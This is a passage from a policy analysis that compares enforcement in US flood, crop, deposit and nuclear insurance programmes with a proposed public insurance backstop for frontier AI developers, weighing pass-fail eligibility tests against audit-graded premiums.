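The US government has attached conditions to public insurance for decades. It sells flood insurance only where the local government controls building in flood-prone areas, and it subsidises crop insurance only for farmers who protect soil and wetlands. Both programmes have run long enough to show how well officials check such conditions and what they do when someone breaks them.

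### The flood programme's bargain

Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, after finding that private insurers couldn't offer flood cover on reasonable terms and that disaster relief was costing the government more and more. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025) explains that towns, cities and counties can choose whether to join. Those that do must adopt and enforce minimum rules for building in the floodplain, and their residents can then buy federal flood insurance. By December 2025, more than 22,700 communities had joined and the programme had over 4.6 million policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Happens If the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Lapses?* (2025).

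The condition applies to the community because one homeowner can't do much alone to reduce flood risk. The council decides who may build by the river, and a new housing estate on raised ground can push floodwater into older houses nearby.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the programme, maps each community's high-risk zone, where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year. Over a 30-year mortgage, a house there has at least a 26% chance of flooding (1 − 0.99³⁰).

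eCFR's *Flood plain management criteria for flood-prone areas*, the text of the federal regulation, sets the rules for the zone. The community must require a permit for every new building or other development. The lowest floor of a new house must be at or above the height that a 1% flood would reach. Nobody may build in the floodway, the channel that has to stay clear to carry the flood, unless an engineering study shows that the water wouldn't rise. On exposed coasts new buildings must stand on piles or columns, and an engineer or architect must certify the design.

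Owners who substantially improve an old house, or repair damage worth more than half its value, must bring it up to the same standard. The repair requirement is the hardest to enforce, because inspectors have to impose it just after a disaster on people who have lost their homes.

The rules get stricter as FEMA supplies better data. A community without detailed maps needs to require only permits, secure anchoring and flood-resistant construction. An AI scheme could copy this by requiring monitoring and secure storage of model weights now, then adding limits on measured failure rates as tests improve.

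But measurement has been slow even for floods. A new map usually takes three to five years, and some rural communities still use maps from the 1980s. In 2017 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, reported that only 42% of the programme's mapped miles met FEMA's standard for current data, against a goal of 80%.

### Why mortgage lenders matter

Federal agencies and federally regulated lenders must require flood insurance on any mortgage for a building in the high-risk zone, so many residents need it even if they don't want it. A town can stay out of the programme, but a buyer there would then have to find private cover or a lender whom the requirement doesn't bind. Councils deciding whether to join therefore have to consider property sales as well as floods.

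The Congressional Research Service cites a study of New York City that helps show how strong the requirement is.

| Share of properties with flood insurance | With a mortgage | Without a mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| In the high-risk zone | 73% | 37% |
| Outside it | 37% | 32% |

Inside the zone, owners with mortgages are 36 percentage points more likely than other owners to have insurance, compared with 5 points outside it, where the requirement doesn't apply. If mortgage holders differ from other owners in the same way on both sides of the line, the requirement adds about 31 points.

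This supports the earlier argument that compulsory insurance makes an eligibility test stronger, but it also shows the limits of leaving enforcement to private companies. In New York City, 27% of the owners who were required to have insurance in 2016 didn't have it. A 2006 study put compliance as low as 43% in the Midwest. The rule also doesn't cover owners without mortgages or anyone outside the mapped zone, so most people at risk are uninsured. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in October 2026 that almost 90% of at-risk properties lack flood cover (*Flood Insurance*).

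### Probation and suspension

A community that neglects its rules goes through several stages, which eCFR's *Suspension of community eligibility* sets out.

1. FEMA gives the community 90 days' notice of the violations and writes to every policyholder there.
2. If the community doesn't fix them, FEMA puts it on probation. Residents can still buy and renew policies, but each policy costs an extra $50 a year.
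3. If the community misses the deadlines set during probation, it has 30 days to argue against suspension. FEMA must also give 30 days' written notice before suspending it.
4. During suspension, nobody in the community can buy or renew federal flood insurance. To return, the community must formally commit itself to enforcement and show that it has corrected its failures. FEMA can make it wait up to a year.

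FEMA suspends a community without first putting it on probation if the community repeals its rules or fails to adopt adequate ones within six months of receiving new flood data. FEMA can't remove a community for having too many claims.

The stages resemble the staged response suggested earlier for an AI developer that fails in mid-term, but probation, the early stage, is very weak. The surcharge has been $50 since October 1992. In March 2025 the average policy cost about $1,000 a year including fees, so probation adds roughly 5%. Homeowners pay the surcharge, while the council that ignored the violations pays nothing directly. FEMA is relying on angry residents to press the council.

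Suspension is severe by comparison. A suspended community loses access to insurance and can also lose federal disaster aid and construction money for its flood zone. An official who finds a few badly built houses has to choose between a penalty that hardly anyone will notice and one that could disrupt the local housing market.

### Points, classes and discounts

In 1990 FEMA added the Community Rating System, which rewards communities for doing more than the minimum. FEMA's *Community Rating System* lists 19 creditable activities in four categories: public information, mapping and regulations, flood damage reduction, and warning and response. Communities earn points for each activity and move up one class for every 500 points. Class 10 gets no discount, Class 9 gets 5%, and so on up to Class 1, which needs 4,500 points and gets 45%.

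Take an invented coastal town.

| What the town does | Points |
|---|---|
| Answers residents' questions about flood maps | 90 |
| Sends out leaflets and holds public meetings | 250 |
| Requires new houses to be higher than the federal minimum | 500 |
| Keeps part of the floodplain free of buildings | 600 |
| Controls storm water from new developments | 200 |
| Keeps its drains and streams clear | 250 |
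| Runs a flood warning system | 150 |
| **Total** | **2,040** |

The total puts the town in Class 6, which covers 2,000 to 2,499 points and earns a 20% discount. A homeowner whose full-risk premium is $1,000 saves $200 a year. If the town lost 41 points, it would fall to Class 7 and the saving would drop to $150.

Those thresholds distort the incentive slightly. A town with 1,999 points gets the same discount as one with 1,500, so a town just below a boundary has a reason to look for the cheapest points. FEMA's manual reduces this distortion by giving far more credit for strong measures, with up to about 2,000 points for preserving open space, against 350 for outreach. Most points still reward activities rather than lower losses. FEMA has been redesigning the system to reward "measurable actions" that reduce flood risk.

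FEMA funds the discounts by adding a charge to every policy in the state, including those in towns that get no discount, so the federal government doesn't pay for them. Suppose a state has two towns, each with $10 million in full-risk premiums, and only the first has earned a 20% discount. The discount costs $2 million, so FEMA needs a 10% charge on all $20 million. The first town's residents then pay $9 million in total and the second town's pay $11 million.

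If the second town earns a 5% discount, the discounts cost $2.5 million and the charge rises to 12.5%. The second town's residents pay $10.75 million, still more than they would without the rating system. The Congressional Research Service says this can happen in states where many communities have high discounts. An AI pool that financed discounts this way would make competitors pay for a well-run developer's discount.

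### Do higher-rated communities lose less?

FEMA estimates that its own programme's minimum rules prevent almost $2.4 billion in flood losses a year. Independent researchers have mostly studied the rating system, where they can compare communities that do more with those that do less.

The planning researchers Wesley Highfield and Samuel Brody published two of the main studies. In a 2013 study, they tracked about 450 communities in the rating system from 1999 to 2009 and found that building higher than the minimum and protecting open space were among the activities associated with lower insured damage. In a 2017 study, they matched communities in the system with similar ones outside it and estimated that participation reduced insured losses by about 40%.

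The first finding is more useful for designing a test because it separates work that keeps water out of houses from work that mainly produces records. The second is encouraging, but matching can't remove every difference between the two groups.

Communities choose whether to join, and the choice depends partly on size. A 5% discount saves $5,000 a year in a town with 100 policies at $1,000 each, which wouldn't pay for someone to do the paperwork. In a city with 50,000 such policies, it saves $2.5 million. About 1,500 of some 23,000 communities take part, but they have about three-quarters of the policyholders, according to *NFIP Code Blue*, a March 2026 article from the Association of State Floodplain Managers. Cities that can afford a floodplain manager probably also have better engineers and drains, so they might have had lower flood losses even without the program.

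The timing of entry can also make a programme look more effective than it is. Suppose a town has one $20 million flood every 20 years on average, or $1 million in losses a year, and joins just after a flood. Its losses in the five years before joining averaged $4 million a year. Over the next five years they would be expected to average $1 million a year even if joining did nothing, so losses would appear to fall by 75%.

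The rating system also looks less effective than it is because its discounts persuade more people to buy insurance, which increases the number of claims after a flood even if the water damages no more houses. Researchers can adjust for the number of policies, but this may not remove the bias, because the new customers may live in safer or riskier places than the old ones.

Despite these problems, the evidence is much better than anything available for AI, because it covers hundreds of communities that flood repeatedly and researchers can check which ones raised their houses.

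### How well FEMA enforces the rules

FEMA and state officials check enforcement through community assistance visits, inspecting permits and buildings. These visits reach only a small share of communities each year, and in 2020 GAO told FEMA to improve its oversight.

Two earlier reviews commissioned by FEMA estimated that 70% to 85% of communities complied with the minimum standards, and that only 58% to 70% of buildings fully met them. If those compliance rates still held across 22,700 communities, between 3,400 and 6,800 would be falling short. FEMA has never suspended close to that many for poor enforcement. It more routinely suspends communities for failing to adopt a new map or ordinance, because officials only have to check whether the document arrived. These communities get letters six months, 90 days and 30 days before suspension, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suspension of Community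 Eligibility*.

FEMA therefore enforces the paper requirement more readily than the practical one. A surveyor can check compliance by measuring the height of a floor, but a shortage of staff and reluctance to punish violations limit enforcement.

A dispute in Lee County, Florida, tested that willingness in 2024. Hurricane Ian had badly damaged the county in September 2022, leaving thousands of owners to repair or rebuild. In March 2024 FEMA told the county and four of its municipalities, Cape Coral, Bonita Springs, Estero and Fort Myers Beach, that they would lose their 25% discounts that October. FEMA cited unpermitted work, poor records and weak monitoring of rebuilding in the flood zone. Local officials and members of Congress protested, and FEMA gave the communities more time to produce evidence.

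In July, FEMA let the county, Cape Coral, Bonita Springs and Estero keep the discount. Fort Myers Beach, a small island town that Hurricane Ian had devastated, lost its discount and went on probation in November.

The threat probably did some good, because the communities had to find their records and deal with violations. A homeowner with a $1,000 premium who loses a 25% discount pays $250 more a year, five times the probation surcharge. But FEMA acted a year and a half after the storm, when much of the rebuilding was done, and it withdrew the threat everywhere except in one small town. The larger communities may have had better evidence, but the outcome is also consistent with officials finding it easier to penalise a place with few voters.

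FEMA can also deny the discount to the owner of a single building that breaks local floodplain rules, without affecting the neighbours. This is fairer than charging a whole town for one illegal house, but FEMA has to know about the house first.

The rating system also depends on a contractor, and a single one handled its operations from 1990 until early 2026. ASFPM reported in March that FEMA had cancelled the contract, which put annual recertifications, verification visits and upgrades on hold. FEMA denied that it planned to pause or end the programme and accused the contractor of spreading false information. The Ledger-Transcript, a New Hampshire newspaper, identified the contractor as Verisk.

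Lake County, another Florida county, was due to move from a 15% discount on flood insurance premiums to 20% on October 1. Dickey (2026), in *Lake County appeals to lawmakers regarding flood insurance premium discounts*, reported in May that the upgrade was on hold. The county had done the work for the upgrade, but nobody was available to confirm it. An AI scheme with only two or three qualified auditors could leave a developer in the same position, and would also be unable to downgrade a developer that had become more dangerous.

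### A programme that keeps expiring

Simpson (2026) reported in *National Flood Insurance Program Could Lapse (Again) This Week* that, as of December 7, 2026, FEMA could sell new flood policies only until 11:59 p.m. on December 11 unless Congress acted. Congress last gave the flood programme a long-term authorisation in 2012, and it expired in September 2017. Lawmakers had passed 36 short-term extensions between then and October 2026, according to Hemenway (2026) in *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December*.

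Congress has sometimes missed the deadline for reauthorising the National Flood Insurance Program, which lapsed for 43 days during the government shutdown of October and November 2025 and for two days in February 2026. Existing policies stay in force during a lapse, but FEMA can't issue new ones, and the amount it can borrow from the Treasury to pay claims falls from about $30 billion to $1 billion. The National Association of Realtors estimates that a lapse disrupts about 1,300 property sales a day.

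During the 2025 lapse in the National Flood Insurance Program, some lenders stopped requiring buyers to have flood insurance. Communities' safety rules stayed in force, but for six weeks the federal government couldn't offer new customers the insurance that was meant to be the reward for adopting those rules. AI developers might likewise hesitate to spend $50 million a year qualifying for cover that could disappear in the next budget dispute. Congress could reduce the problem by authorising an AI backstop for ten years or more and specifying what happens to existing cover when the authorisation expires.

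Congress has also struggled to charge for the risk. The programme owes the Treasury about $22.5 billion, even though Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017. Since 2021 FEMA has phased in premiums based on each property's own flood risk, which raised premiums for about two-thirds of policies in the first year. But the law limits yearly increases to 18% for main homes and 25% for most other properties. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a GAO estimate that 95% of policies might not reach their full-risk price until 2037. If lawmakers hesitate to charge homeowners for a risk that engineers can estimate house by house, they may also hold down a premium that rests on disputed judgements about AI.

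### Crop insurance and the conservation conditions

Crop insurance is closer in structure to public reinsurance. Private companies sell farmers policies against bad harvests and falling prices. The government sets the premium rates, reinsures the companies and pays about 62% of farmers' premiums on average.

The 1985 farm law made many federal farm benefits depend on conservation. To keep them, a farmer who grows crops on highly erodible land must follow an approved plan to protect the soil, and a farmer who drains a wetland to plant crops can lose them. Congress removed crop insurance subsidies from the benefits covered by these conditions in 1996 and put them back in the 2014 farm law. The 2014 law also ended the direct payments that had given many farmers a reason to comply, so the conditions would have been much less effective if they had not covered crop insurance subsidies again.

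Farmers certify on a form that they comply with the rules. A farmer who breaks them can still buy crop insurance, but without the subsidy, so the farmer in the example would pay the full $10,000. The farmer loses the subsidy starting in the next insurance year after using up all appeals within the Department of Agriculture. Farmers whom the 2014 law brought under the soil rules for the first time had five years to comply.

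This penalty is sensible in one respect, since the farmer doesn't lose cover in the middle of a drought. An AI scheme could do the same by withdrawing a discount first and cover only later. The penalty would work less well on a developer that doesn't value the cover, unless insurance is compulsory.

Economists at the Department of Agriculture estimated that the conditions could account for as much as a quarter of the fall in cropland erosion between 1982 and 1997. The share is uncertain because farmers were also adopting cheaper ways to plant without ploughing during those years, and the government was paying some of them to stop farming fragile land. The estimate also comes from a time when farmers who broke the conditions stood to lose most federal farm payments, so it is weak evidence of what the crop insurance subsidy achieves by itself.

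Federal auditors have repeatedly found weak enforcement of the conservation rules. In 2003 GAO reported that nearly half of the Agriculture Department's conservation field offices weren't carrying out the rules as required. Some offices lacked staff, and some employees were uncomfortable enforcing the rules against farmers they also advised. Another agency in the department waived many of the penalties without adequate justification, which gave field staff less reason to report violations.

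In 2016 the department's inspector general found that the 2015 sample of land chosen for yearly checks included none in ten states, because the list it was drawn from was incomplete. An auditor faces the same weakness when an AI developer supplies the list of test runs.

In 2021, GAO reviewed the wetland rules again and found that the yearly checks had caught fewer than five farmers a year in North and South Dakota, which have hundreds of thousands of tracts of farmland and many of the country's remaining wetlands. Because the checks cover only a small random sample, it is unclear whether almost everyone complies or most violations are missed. GAO wanted the department to consider aiming its checks at the riskiest land.

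The conservation rules also protect people other than the insured. Draining a wet corner of a field may make a farmer's harvest more reliable but increase the neighbours' flood risk. Officials can't tell from insurance claims whether the wetland rule works, so they have to measure wetlands directly. Much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would likewise fall on people who never bought the product.

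### How far the comparison goes

Several differences limit what either programme can teach about AI.

| | Flood insurance | Crop insurance | A public AI backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must meet the condition | More than 22,700 communities | Hundreds of thousands of farmers | About a dozen developers |
| What officials can measure | Floor heights, permits, past floods | Soil plans, drained land, harvests | Whether controls ran, but not the chance of a catastrophe |
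| How often insured losses occur | Every year | Every year | No catastrophe so far |
| First serious penalty | A lost discount or a $50 surcharge | A lost subsidy | Undecided |
| Who suffers if cover ends | Homeowners and buyers | The farmer | The developer and its victims |

The most important difference between floods and AI catastrophes is how often they happen. If 1,000 communities each have a 1% chance of a major flood every year, about ten will flood in an average year, and researchers can compare the damage in strict and lax towns. If six AI developers held a certificate that halved their risk of a catastrophe, from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 2,000, and six others didn't, the certified group would cause an average of 0.3 catastrophes in a century and the others 0.6. That is too few to tell whether the certificate worked, so the flood studies can't show that an AI eligibility test would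 reduce losses.

Flood and crop insurance do show which kinds of condition deserve trust. Engineers understood the physical reason a raised floor reduces flood damage before anyone collected claims data. The containment and weight security discussed earlier are conditions of this kind. A requirement to distribute leaflets is harder to defend on this basis.

The enforcement record of flood and crop insurance is more relevant to AI, because enforcement depends more on officials than on the hazard being insured. Both programmes let people certify or describe their own compliance and then check a small fraction of them. The best excuse FEMA and the Department of Agriculture have is that there are too many participants to inspect. Officials running an AI scheme could not use it, because they would have only a dozen developers to check.

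Refusing cover is harder, though, when a program insures only a few parties. If FEMA suspended Fort Myers Beach, more than 22,000 other communities would be unaffected. Ending cover for one of a few leading AI developers could disrupt customers across the country, and FEMA backed down over a flood discount in Cape Coral, where much less was at stake.

Officials would need a penalty they were willing to impose. Losing a 25% discount got Lee County's attention, and losing $50 a year probably wouldn't have. The $300 billion company's cover costs the state $80 million in an average year, and a 25% surcharge on a premium of that size would be $20 million. That is less than the $50 million the company might save by neglecting security. To change its decision, the surcharge would have to be more than 62.5% of the premium, or more than 2.5 times the percentage Lee County lost.

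## Pass-fail tests or premiums graded by audit

Officials can add a surcharge only to an existing premium, and most of the AI proposals don't settle how to combine the premium with the safety test. A government has three options. It can set a test and charge the same premium to every developer that passes. It can cover every developer without a test and base each premium on the risk that auditors find. Or it can set a minimum test and grade the premiums of those that pass.

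### Three developers and three ways to charge them

Suppose developers A, B and C could each cause a $100 billion accident, of which the scheme would pay $80 billion. The yearly chance of such an accident is 1 in 8,000 for A, 1 in 2,000 for B and 1 in 400 for C, so the scheme's expected yearly losses are $10 million, $40 million and $200 million. Assume for now that officials know these figures exactly, and that their test admits developers whose expected losses are under $50 million a year.

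| | A pays | B pays | C pays | Scheme collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and flat premium | $25 million | $25 million | No cover | $50 million |
| Graded premium, no test | $10 million | $40 million | $200 million | $250 million |
| Test and graded premium | $10 million | $40 million | No cover | $50 million |

The flat premium covers the scheme's expected losses on A and B, but A pays $15 million too much and B $15 million too little. Neither would pay less if it became safer. If A halves its risk, it still pays $25 million, and so does B if it lets its expected losses rise to $49 million. Officials could reset the premium each year to the members' average, but B would then get back only half of what it saved the scheme, or a twelfth in a pool of 12 developers. A would do best to leave the scheme if the law allowed it.

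C gains nothing by cutting its expected losses from $200 million to $60 million, but it gains cover by cutting them to $49 million. The test therefore gives developers just above the threshold a strong incentive to reduce expected losses, but gives little incentive to those far above or safely below it.

With a graded premium, a developer saves $1 million for every $1 million of risk it removes, whatever its initial level of risk. The scheme also collects $200 million a year from C, the developer most likely of the three to cause a payout. Even C has a 97.5% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, so accident records are too short to base premiums on, and the scheme has to use audits instead.

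### What happens when audits miss half of a change

Suppose B improves its containment and cuts its expected losses from $40 million to $20 million. Its auditors detect half of the improvement and put the new figure at $30 million. B's premium falls by $10 million instead of $20 million, so its reward for safety halves. In general,

reward = d × ΔL

where *ΔL* is the fall in expected losses and *d* is the share of it that audits detect.

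If the containment work cost $15 million, taxpayers would want B to do it, but B would lose $5 million by doing so. Because of the same error, B could also profit from taking fewer precautions. If it dropped precautions that cost $15 million a year and this added $20 million to the scheme's expected losses, its premium would rise by only $10 million, leaving it $5 million better off.

Officials could double the rate, moving the premium by $2 million for each $1 million of change that auditors detect. This would restore the right reward if audits missed half of every change. More likely, an auditor sees all the benefit of better access logs and none of the benefit of a redesigned test environment. B would then receive twice the value of the logs and still get nothing for the redesign, so the higher rate would draw even more effort towards work that auditors can see.

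The co-payment suggested earlier as a remedy for gaming would restore part of the reward. If B bears a share *s* of the scheme's losses itself and its premium pays for the rest, then

reward = s × ΔL + d × (1 − s) × ΔL

With a 10% co-payment and a 50% detection rate, B gains $11 million from its $20 million improvement, $2 million through the co-payment and $9 million through the premium. But B would owe $8 billion after an accident.

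### When officials can't price the risk

An audit can be accurate enough for a pass-fail test but too rough to set a premium. Suppose the auditors no longer know where each developer started, and their estimates can be too high or too low by a factor of two. They might put A anywhere from $5 million to $20 million, B from $20 million to $80 million and C from $100 million to $400 million. The test still admits A and refuses C, and can be wrong only about B. A graded premium might charge B four times as much one year as the next, with no change in its conduct.

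If the estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, the ranges become $1 million to $100 million for A, $4 million to $400 million for B and $20 million to $2 billion for C. Any of the three could fall on either side of the line. Errors that large are plausible for AI. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers' and government experts' estimates of the chance of a reactor accident differed by a factor of fifty, even though engineers understood reactor accidents far better than anyone now understands AI catastrophes.

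Partial detection also causes problems for the pass-fail test. If auditors detect only half of any improvement, C could eliminate its risk and they would still estimate it at $100 million, twice the limit. A test based on estimated risk would therefore exclude C even after it had reformed.

A major advantage of a pass-fail test is that it doesn't require an estimate of risk. An auditor can check whether C monitors its tool-using runs without knowing how many dollars the monitoring is worth. Cyber insurers required multifactor authentication in this way, and Trout suggests that AI insurers could likewise require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read.

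Even with better audits, a premium may not deter dangerous conduct. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could pay C's $200 million premium, 1% of its revenue, and carry on as before. The premium would reflect only the scheme's expected payouts, which leave out losses above the scheme's limit and harm for which courts never award damages. At $200 million a year, C would also need 400 years to pay in the $80 billion that one accident would cost. Officials who think some conduct is too dangerous to allow at any price would need a rule against it.

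### What a price can do that a test can't

In his 2024 proposal for fees on training runs, Trout argues that a fee makes a distant danger part of a developer's ordinary costs. Without the fee, the developer faces only a large and uncertain bill at some unknown date. The survey on which the fee is based would name particular disasters, so the developer could see which risks to reduce to lower its fee. Under a pass-fail test, a developer that has already passed gains nothing by improving further.

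His later article adds a psychological argument. People often treat very small chances as zero, and founders of technology start-ups tend to be more optimistic than most. A manager may dismiss a 1-in-400 chance of disaster but would have to take a $200 million bill into account.

Even a crude price discourages a company from expanding a risky activity. Trout accepts Schwarcz and Wolff's prediction that AI insurers will set prices mainly by a company's size and industry, which would do little to make it more careful. If C's premium depended only on how many AI agents its customers ran, C would save nothing by making each agent safer, but it would have to weigh the extra premium before doubling their number. Trout thinks competition probably leads developers to release products faster and more widely than is good for society. If so, a crude price corrects part of the problem.

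The existing American backstops don't go even this far. Trout describes the charges in the nuclear and terrorism programmes as essentially flat. Carpenter and colleagues explain that the Treasury later recovers much of what it spends under the terrorism programme through surcharges on commercial insurance. Policyholders would pay these surcharges however careful they had been.

A high price could also make a company less careful. Trout discusses a finding by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that a company takes less care when low profits threaten it more than accidents do. If C is losing money, a $200 million bill might lead it to cut the safety work that auditors can't see. Trout is less worried, because insurance also protects a company's cash flow from sudden shocks. Nobody has tested which effect would be stronger for an AI developer.

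*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds priced by investors. Developers would pay investors a yearly rate made up of a base charge and a surcharge that depends on an independent index of audited safety practices. The commentary assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand four to six times that amount on top, so developers would pay 10% to 14%. At those rates, five developers paying about $10 million each could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover.

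That is less than 1% of the $80 billion layer. But a developer that convinced investors its risk had halved would pay 5% to 7% instead of 10% to 14%. On $100 million of cover, it would save $5 million to $7 million, while its expected loss fell by only $1 million. Because investors charge so much for uncertainty, a developer would save a lot by becoming safer even if the index detected only half of the improvement. However, nobody has built the index yet, and investors would have to trust it before they lowered their prices.

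### When a rule and a price work better together

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out when a society should rely on safety rules, lawsuits or both. A company usually knows its own risks better than a regulator does, which favours letting it choose its precautions and pay for the harm it causes. But lawsuits do little when the company can't pay the damages or the victims never sue. When regulators know too little and lawsuits are too weak, Shavell argued, society should use both, and regulators should set a lower standard than they would without lawsuits. Unusually dangerous companies will then exceed the minimum because they fear being sued.

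In this argument, a graded premium works like a lawsuit, except that the developer pays in advance, so its limited assets matter less as long as the law makes the insurance compulsory. The weak point is detecting changes in risk. A premium that reflects only half of a change in risk gives the same weak incentive as a court that holds the company liable half the time.

Suppose better protection for model weights costs any developer $50 million a year and would cut C's expected losses by $80 million. At a 50% detection rate, C's premium would fall by only $40 million, so C wouldn't buy the protection. A rule requiring it would make C buy it, but would also make A spend $50 million to cut its expected losses by perhaps $4 million. Officials should therefore keep the minimum modest, or tie it to what a developer's models can do, and use premiums to encourage further measures. C will then go beyond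 the minimum wherever a measure costs less than half of what it saves the scheme.

### Deposit insurance

US federal deposit insurance has for more than thirty years combined a pass-fail test with a graded premium. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits up to $250,000 per customer at each bank. A new bank must get a charter and the FDIC's approval before it can offer insured accounts, and examiners then inspect and rate it.

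Until 1993 every insured bank paid the same premium rate, and a separate federal fund also charged a flat rate to savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages. In the 1980s hundreds of these associations became insolvent. The fund lacked the money to close them, so regulators let many stay open. Their insured depositors had no reason to leave, and their owners, who had little left to lose, made riskier loans without paying a higher premium. The flat rate and the failure to enforce the entry standard both contributed to a clean-up that cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

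Congress responded in 1991 with risk-based premiums and a timetable for intervention. As a bank's capital shrinks, regulators must impose stricter limits on it. If its tangible capital falls to 2% of its assets, they must normally close it within 90 days.

Under the rates that took effect in 2023, a small bank with one of the two best examination ratings has a starting rate of 0.05% to 0.18% of its assets minus tangible capital. For a bank with one of the two worst ratings, the range is 0.18% to 0.32%. The highest starting rate is about six times the lowest, but C in the example is 20 times as risky as A, so A would still subsidise C on this scale.

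Risk-based rates also nearly disappeared from 1996 to 2006. The insurance fund was full, a law stopped the FDIC from charging well-capitalised banks with good ratings, and more than nine in ten banks paid nothing. The fund's balance fell below zero in 2009, after the financial crisis. An AI scheme would come under pressure to waive premiums sooner than the FDIC did, because it would probably go many years without a claim and its members would ask why they were still paying.

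The timetable for closing banks has a mixed record as well. GAO concluded in 2011 that failed banks that had been put on it cost the deposit insurance fund about as much as comparable failed banks that had not. Falling capital is a late sign of trouble, because the bad loans are years old by then.

### The nuclear mutual

The owners of American nuclear plants combine inspection, minimum standards and variable premiums in a scheme the government does not run. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects every plant and grades it from 1 (best) to 5. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) describes INPO's annual meeting, where the chief executives see one another's grades in a closed room, a method one of them called "management by embarrassment".

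INPO has no legal power to shut a plant, but it can put pressure on the people who run one. When Philadelphia Electric repeatedly failed to fix problems at its Peach Bottom plant, an INPO panel criticised its senior managers so harshly that the company's board pushed them into early retirement.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the plant owners' mutual insurer, covers damage to the plants themselves and the cost of cleaning them up. Its 2014 policy for the two-reactor South Texas Project includes both a pass-fail test and a premium. Clark (2015) filed the policy with the NRC in *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection*.

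- If INPO gives the plant a grade of 5, the owner must tell NEIL within seven days and pay any extra premium that NEIL demands.
- The plant must meet NEIL's own minimum standards "to be insurable". If it doesn't, NEIL can raise the premium or the deductible, normally from the 31st day after notice, or suspend cover for the property concerned.
- If NEIL finds dangerous equipment, it can ask the owner to take it out of service, and can suspend the relevant cover at once if the owner refuses.
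- The policy ends automatically if INPO suspends or cancels the owner's membership and nobody tells NEIL within five business days.

Under NEIL's 2014 wording, an owner that lost its INPO membership and reported this promptly would not lose its cover automatically, although NEIL's board could still cancel the policy with 60 days' notice. This is narrower than the membership requirement people often describe.

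Reactor owners can't avoid NEIL's requirements by switching insurers. They must carry insurance for cleaning up their own sites, and only NEIL currently provides it, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. NEIL also requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral, because it can call on each of them for up to ten times its annual premium, Captive International reports. For South Texas that meant up to $47.85 million on a premium of $4.785 million. NEIL had never made such a call. A public AI scheme could copy this financial test, since a developer that can't pay its share of the industry pool leaves its rivals to pay more.

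The premiums are small. Taylor and Wolak put average wholesale electricity prices at $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour and a nuclear plant's running costs at about $15, so a 1,000-megawatt reactor earned roughly $0.8 million to $1.1 million a day above those costs. The average liability premium for a whole site, about $1.5 million a year, is less than two days of those earnings. A plant's owner has much more to fear from a shutdown, or from the other chief executives, than from a higher premium.

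American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the liability cover, inspects each site and can add a surcharge for poor engineering. Trout reports that the pool's ratings agree fairly well with the NRC's reports and with INPO's safety index. The agreement is good evidence that competent inspectors reach similar conclusions about a plant, but accidents are too rare to show whether the ratings predict them.

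INPO's reports also became less candid when more people read them. INPO used to send them to the whole industry, and their authors softened the wording to protect the companies. When it began giving each report only to the plant's owner, its chief executive said, discussions of problems became more open. Attaching money to every grade could make the reports less candid again. The South Texas policy limits this danger by naming only the worst grade as a reason for an extra charge, so an inspector's choice between a 2 and a 3 doesn't affect what the plant pays under that clause.

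### Would the state really refuse?

An eligibility test works only if the state is willing to turn developers away. NEIL's threat to deny insurance is believable partly because the public can do without any single reactor. Taylor and Wolak observe that power companies can make electricity in other ways, so one accident could destroy the whole nuclear industry's prospects, and its members therefore police one another. Banks face less of this pressure because people regard finance as essential.

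Frontier AI is becoming more like finance. Trout notes that administrations of both parties increasingly treat the industry as critical to national security and the economy. If one of its few main suppliers failed the test, customers, investors and the Pentagon would quickly object, and officials would probably find a reason to grant an extension, as regulators did for the savings and loans.

Trout also gives reasons to doubt that a rescue is certain. His brief look at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, where the responsible companies were easy to identify, suggests that government charity was quite limited. He adds that people who expect an AI disaster to cause a public backlash against the industry should expect less of a bailout. A backlash might make officials tougher on the owners, but it would not give them a reason to abandon the victims.

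For example, when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, more than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. The shareholders lost their investment and the senior managers lost their jobs, but officials couldn't refuse to cover the depositors. The government protected all deposits, using an exception in the 1991 law for threats to the financial system.

In the example, suppose the state would pay three-quarters of C's $80 billion after an accident even though C had failed the test. C would then cost the state an expected $150 million a year and pay no premium. Including A and B, the state would collect $50 million a year and expect to pay $200 million. With a graded premium and no test, it would collect $250 million and expect to pay the same amount. Unless refusing to insure C makes it safer or closes it down, taxpayers would do better to insure it at a high price.

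Refusing cover also removes the most dangerous developer from the scheme's inspections. If cover is voluntary, C can keep training models without audits or a duty to report near misses, and officials will know less about it than about the safer developers they insure. Compulsory insurance prevents this, but refusing cover then means closing C, so the scheme depends even more on officials being willing to refuse.

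The state could let private companies, which don't face voters, make some of the refusals. If every developer had to buy its first layer of cover from an insurer, as Weil proposes, an insurer that declined C would in effect have failed it. AI Frontiers similarly argues that if investors won't buy catastrophe bonds at a plausible price, the danger may be greater than officials assumed. But an insurer may also refuse because it doesn't understand the risk. Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout expects some to sell a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but expects the market to fail much above $500 million. After an accident, insurers might all withdraw at once, leaving even careful developers without cover.

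Refusal is easier for bank regulators because the FDIC can close a bank on a Friday and reopen its branches on Monday under another bank or a temporary one that it runs itself, so customers barely notice. An AI scheme would need a similar legal power to let an outside operator keep C's existing models running for hospitals and banks while C's owners lost control. Without it, a threat to close one of the largest developers would have little credibility.

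### Adding to the premium or replacing it

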